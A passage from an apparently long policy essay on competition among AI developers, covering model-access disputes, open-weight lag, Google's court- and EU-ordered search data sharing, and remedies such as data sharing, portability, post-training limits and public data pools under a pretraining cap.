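OpenAI never carried out the plan. On November 12 it temporarily extended access. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on November 30. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and adds its GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has disclosed the price.

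A smaller firm might not have had the same bargaining power. According to AI Central, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. A start-up that gathers user data through a product built on a rival's model can lose access to the model, and then lose the customers who came for it and the data they provide.

Open weights offer more protection, because a firm that has downloaded them can keep using them. But Cursor still needed partners. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor accessed Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. Moonshot also has no contractual obligation to publish its next model. If a cap made post-training the main source of improvement, developers might prefer to keep their best post-trained models private, while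 older base models remained available.

### What the open-weight lag can show

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that models with public weights lagged the leading models by about four months. Developers with much smaller audiences than OpenAI or Google were therefore reaching similar levels within months, which makes it hard to believe that user data already gave the largest AI firms a decisive advantage.

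However, the lag doesn't measure the effect of user data alone. Developers of open models don't necessarily lack users: Meta and DeepSeek have released strong open models while running popular chatbots. The leaders also had more pretraining compute than most of their followers, so the lag reflects a difference in compute as well as any difference in data, and a cap would change only the difference in compute. Followers can also train on leaders' outputs, as Musk admitted in court that xAI had done with OpenAI's models, so some of what the leaders learn from users may reach their rivals indirectly.

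A single estimate also doesn't show whether the gap is growing. A constant lag of four months would mean a larger gap in quality when progress is fast than when it is slow. If a cap slowed the leaders, followers could remain four months behind and still be much closer in quality.

The lag also depends on what the tests measure. When Cursor tested both models, Kimi scored 12 points below GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 28 points below it on CursorBench, whose vague requests are closer to everyday work. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, and Cursor designed CursorBench. But if the pattern is general, estimates based on public benchmarks understate how far behind the leaders customers would find open models. Composer 2, built on the same Kimi base, reduced the gap on CursorBench to less than 3 points, so post-training and additional pretraining on code were enough to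 close much of it.

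## What could regulators do to keep the gap from growing?

A regulator that caps pretraining could also force incumbents to share their data, help users take their own data elsewhere, limit post-training, or pay for data that anyone can use.

| Remedy | Link it weakens | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sharing of user data | Only firms with users have deployment data | Privacy measures, audits and litigation | Entrants may compete less hard while they wait for the data |
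| Portability | Users stay with the incumbent and keep supplying it with data | Small | Easier switching also helps an incumbent with a better product |
| Limits on post-training | Post-training keeps improving existing models | Slower improvements and fixes | Entrants lose a way to catch up |
| Public data and practice tasks | Only firms with users have deployment data | Public money | Anyone can use them to build more capable models |

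### What Google has to share

No regulator appears to have ordered a chatbot developer to share its logs with competitors. The closest precedents concern Google's search engine.

In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized search. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued his final judgment that December. According to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026), Google must give "qualified competitors" its web index and data on users' queries and how they interact with results. It must also license its search results to them. Competitors can use these results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, and this limit is meant to decline over five years, so they will have to build their own search engines.

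Google has to share a one-time snapshot of its data, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Sharma argues that competitors need recent data. If search records lost half their value every six months, a snapshot would have a sixteenth of its original value after two years.

Even this remedy has been slow to reach competitors. The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but in May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google didn't yet have to provide any data. The court's technical committee hadn't settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualifying. That month, Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal because any sharing was still months away. Google can ask again once the government gives the court 45 days'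 notice that sharing will begin. By late October, Mehta was worried about the delays, according to Koenig (2026) in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*. The appeals court will hear the case in January, according to Perlman (2026) in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

It isn't yet certain that AI companies will benefit. Mehta meant the data to help competitors build AI products as well as search engines. Google wants the appeals court to exclude generative AI companies, arguing that their products didn't exist in the period the case covers and that they are thriving without Google's help. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the technical committee told Mehta in November that AI companies could receive Google's search results with a block on "grounding", which means using the results to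 support a chatbot's answers.

The EU has a clearer answer in Article 6(11) of its Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for very large platforms, which requires Google to share anonymized data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must do this, starting in January 2027. AI chatbots with a search function also qualify to receive the data (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

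However, the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lets recipients use the data only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models. A chatbot developer could use it to find better web pages for its model to read, but not to post-train the model. The order therefore helps chatbots compete with Google without giving their developers a substitute for deployment data.

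A firm without users would not get the data. Recipients need an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. They must also have offered search there for two years or, if younger, have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor has to approve their safeguards before they receive the data.

The Commission intervened because Google's licensing program had attracted almost no licensees. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file of about 30 billion rows per quarter, with data that was on average 4.5 months old when it arrived. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text within 13 months, which removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Klein and colleagues found that a small search engine has the most to gain from data on rare queries, so Google's filter removed much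 of what its competitors needed. An incumbent that designs its own dataset can therefore share billions of records that are of very little value to competitors.

Google appealed to the EU's General Court on September 28 and asked for temporary relief. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, says public reports suggest Google wants the court to suspend the data-sharing duty. In the only comparable DMA case so far, the court refused to suspend a decision against ByteDance. Google may have a better case, because it couldn't take back data it had already shared if it later won. The court took about three months to rule on similar requests, so it could decide shortly before the sharing is due to start.

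### Why chat logs are harder to share

The EU's method of anonymizing searches would remove most of what makes a conversation useful for training. Suppose a programmer pastes 200 lines of a company's billing code into a coding agent, rejects its edit and writes a different one. Google has to break up search histories so that recipients can't tell which queries came from the same person. Doing the same here would separate the programmer's correction from the request and the failed edit. Google must also remove unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as names and passwords, which would delete most of the code. A recipient might be left with a short message such as "fix this bug" and no way to tell what a good answer would have been.

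A rule for chat logs would therefore have to keep each exchange together, which makes it much easier to identify people and companies. Business customers' contracts also usually forbid even the developer from training on their records. The European Commission starts from the principle that Google should share the data it uses to improve its own search engine. The same principle would exclude most private company work if regulators applied it to AI developers. An entrant would get the same kinds of records as the incumbent, but neither would get many of the most valuable ones.

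Shared logs would also help little with Cursor's kind of live training, which needs reactions to the current version of a firm's own model. The EU requires Google to wait at least seven days before sharing data about a search, and Cursor could update Composer more than 30 times in that period.

A regulator could require an incumbent to license a reward model trained on its users' reactions, rather than share its logs. An entrant could then score its own model's latest replies without reading users' conversations. This would avoid much of the privacy problem, though reward models can memorize parts of their training data. They also need regular updates. Meta's older reward models did little better than chance on later live chats.

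The EU order also keeps the price low. Google can charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. It can ask for an additional margin if its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it. That exception matters little for a profitable search engine, but a chatbot developer that loses money on free users could plausibly invoke it.

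Sharing agent trajectories would conflict with the purpose of a pretraining cap more directly than sharing searches. A trajectory contains the work of the incumbent's model, so training on it is a form of distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can teach a model to solve problems that its base model couldn't. If a government capped pretraining to limit how many firms have dangerous capabilities, requiring leading developers to share records of their agents finding security flaws would partly defeat that purpose. The government could exclude such records, but ordinary programming sessions also teach skills useful for hacking.

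### Objections and replies

Google's main public objection is privacy. Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026) reports Google's argument that searches can reveal people's health problems and relationships, and that the EU's safeguards are too weak. The Commission replies that Google won't share account details or search histories. Each user will also be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. DuckDuckGo, a search company known for protecting privacy, calls the approach sound, although it competes with Google and could benefit from the data.

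National privacy regulators may still disagree with the Commission. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* points out that they could consider users identifiable even if Google and the recipient followed every rule. The duty to anonymize protects only the person who searches. Data about anyone named in the query remains subject to the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. This would matter more with chatbots, because people paste in whole emails and medical letters that contain private information about others.

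In the US case, Google also argues that sharing would reveal trade secrets it could never recover and discourage competitors from building their own products, according to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'*. The risk to trade secrets is real, since a court can't undo what a competitor has learned. The EU tries to limit dependence on Google by capping each recipient's access at five years and imposing a minimum delay of seven days. Neither rule addresses the possibility that competitors will put in less effort before they receive any data.

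### When the promise of data weakens competition

Hagiu and Wright analyzed mandatory data sharing in their model of two firms that learn from customers. They assume that both firms have the same learning curve and that the incumbent has already learned all it can. In each period, there is some chance that a regulator makes the incumbent share its data with the entrant.

The earlier example shows how customers can lose. The ceiling on learning is 5 points, the discount factor is 0.9, and the entrant has learned nothing but has a starting advantage of 2 points. Without data sharing, the entrant sells below cost to win customers and learn from them. It has to match the deal the incumbent could offer at cost, so customers get 5 points of value in every period.

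If the entrant knows it will get the incumbent's data after one period, it no longer needs customers to learn from, so it stops selling below cost. Its product is worth only 2 points at first, so the incumbent can charge 3 points above cost and keep every customer. Customers then get 2 points of value instead of 5. Once the entrant has the data, it takes over the market, but it only has to match the incumbent's best offer, so customers just return to 5 points. Overall, they are 3 points worse off.

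This happens when the entrant is good enough that it would have offered large discounts without data sharing, but not good enough to win customers before the data arrives. In the example, customers lose if the entrant's starting advantage is between about 1.28 and 5 points, and gain if it is smaller. Without data sharing, an entrant with an advantage of half a point couldn't afford to compete, and the incumbent would leave customers with only half a point of value in every period. With data sharing, customers would get 5 points from the second period on.

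The possible gains in this example are much larger than the losses. Even when customers are worse off, expected profit per customer rises from 6.9 to 18 for the entrant with a 2-point advantage. Hagiu and Wright show that total welfare, which includes the firms' profits, never falls.

But delay makes the problem worse. If the chance of getting the data were only 50% in each period, the entrant would still offer no discounts, and the customers' expected loss would rise from 3 to about 5.5 points in present value. The American case shows how long competitors can wait after a court orders a firm to share. A regulator should therefore settle the format, privacy rules and price before it promises anyone the data.

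A pretraining cap makes data sharing less likely to hurt customers in this way. Entrants couldn't use larger base models to gain a big starting advantage, so more of them would have an advantage below 1.28 points, the range in which customers gain from sharing. When products are free, entrants also have no discounts to withdraw, though they might offer fewer free features.

### Letting users take their history with them

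Portability is less intrusive because each user decides what to move. The GDPR already gives people in the EU the right to get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it on to another. ChatGPT users can download their chat history. Anthropic lets people import memories into Claude by asking their old chatbot to list the information it has about them and pasting in the result.

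This reduces the switching cost created when a product learns about an individual. In the example, a customer who looks only at today's product won't leave an incumbent that knows everything about them unless the entrant is 5 points better. If the customer could take all of that knowledge with them, the entrant would need no advantage. In practice, a list of memories, such as the customer's job, writing preferences and current projects, contains only part of what the old assistant could use.

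Memories have little value for training because they don't show a task, an attempt or whether the attempt succeeded. Full chat histories would be more useful. If 1,000 new users each brought 200 conversations and let the entrant train on them, the entrant would have 200,000, about 14 times as many as the Qwen experiment used. But few people are likely to do this, and their histories might not include ratings or the edits they made outside the chat. The old developer's terms may also forbid competitors from training on its model's replies.

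Portability can help customers who feel stuck switch providers, but the incumbent keeps everything it has learned from them. Portability could even strengthen the data flywheel, because if the incumbent still has the better general model, easier switching also lets it win over the entrant's users.

Regulators would also need new rules to extend the DMA's stricter duties to AI assistants and chatbots. According to Macfarlanes, the act doesn't expressly cover them as a category of core platform service.

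### Limiting post-training as well

A limit on post-training would slow the loop directly, and is the only one of these remedies that would also slow progress in capabilities. If the incumbent could have kept learning from users indefinitely, a strict limit would stop its lead from growing in this way, but might also make its existing lead last much longer.

Hagiu and Wright also argue that privacy rules that slow learning do more harm to the firm that is behind, because it depends more on new data to catch up. In the same example with prices, the entrant normally needs a starting advantage of 1.31 points. It would need 2.22 points if a rule halved the speed at which both firms learned, and 5 if a rule stopped all learning. The incumbent would lose nothing in either case, because it had already reached the ceiling.

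Cursor did most of Composer 2's training after another company had finished the base model. A tight limit on post-training would have prevented a firm without its own base model from competing this way, while the owners of strong existing models could have kept selling them.

A regulator could apply the limit only to developers with many users, and only to training on their own customers' records. Hagiu and Wright accept that rules aimed at incumbents alone might help entrants. Under such a rule, an incumbent could still train on purchased data and practice tasks, as an entrant does. Inspectors would need to trace which records went into each run, including those the developer used to write synthetic examples. They would need to limit the number of records as well as the compute, since fine-tuning on 50,000 good examples takes very little compute.

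Such a limit would delay fixes for faults that affect users, like Composer's needless questions or the English replies that Meta's characters gave to Hindi speakers. A regulator could exempt corrections of serious faults, but the same training run can correct a fault and make an agent more capable, so developers would have a strong incentive to describe improvements as fixes.

### Paying for a public pool

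Governments could also give entrants some data without taking any from incumbents. Researchers have already published several large collections. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each began with about a million conversations, and Baumann and colleagues have collected almost 18,000 coding sessions. These are research projects, so nobody has to keep them current, and they contain little work from inside companies.

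A pool could be useful even if it were smaller than an incumbent's logs. Suppose an incumbent has 100 million records and an entrant has 1 million. If both can use a public pool of 10 million equally good records, they will have 110 million and 11 million, so the incumbent's advantage in data falls from 100-fold to 10-fold. If quality rises with the logarithm of the data, as it did at Bing, this halves the gap in quality due to user data. The pool would also help entrants that have no customers yet, which the EU's search order excludes.

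Even a small pool of expert corrections could help. At the $17 per record assumed earlier, 100,000 corrected attempts at professional tasks would cost about $1.7 million. Replacing them every three months would cost $6.8 million a year, or $136 million a year for 20 professions, which a large government could afford. Publishing the work of professionals who had agreed to it in advance would also raise fewer privacy concerns than ordering a company to share its customers' logs. The experts would still need realistic tasks. A government could take some from its own offices, where employees could record how they used AI agents on work that isn't confidential.

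Practice environments may be an even better use of public money. They don't contain customers' secrets, and each new model can make its own attempts, so the data stays on-policy. An entrant would still need compute to run them, and a cap that counted practice attempts would make the environments less useful.

A public pool could undermine the cap more than any other remedy. With pretraining limited, better tasks and corrections would be among the main ways to make models more capable, and developers in countries without a cap could download them too. The EU vets everyone who receives Google's search data, excludes companies under sanctions and can refuse access for public security reasons. A government could use similar checks for environments that teach dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, and let anyone download environments for tasks such as bookkeeping or translation.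 General coding environments would be the hardest to classify, because entrants need them most and they also make an agent better at finding and exploiting software flaws.
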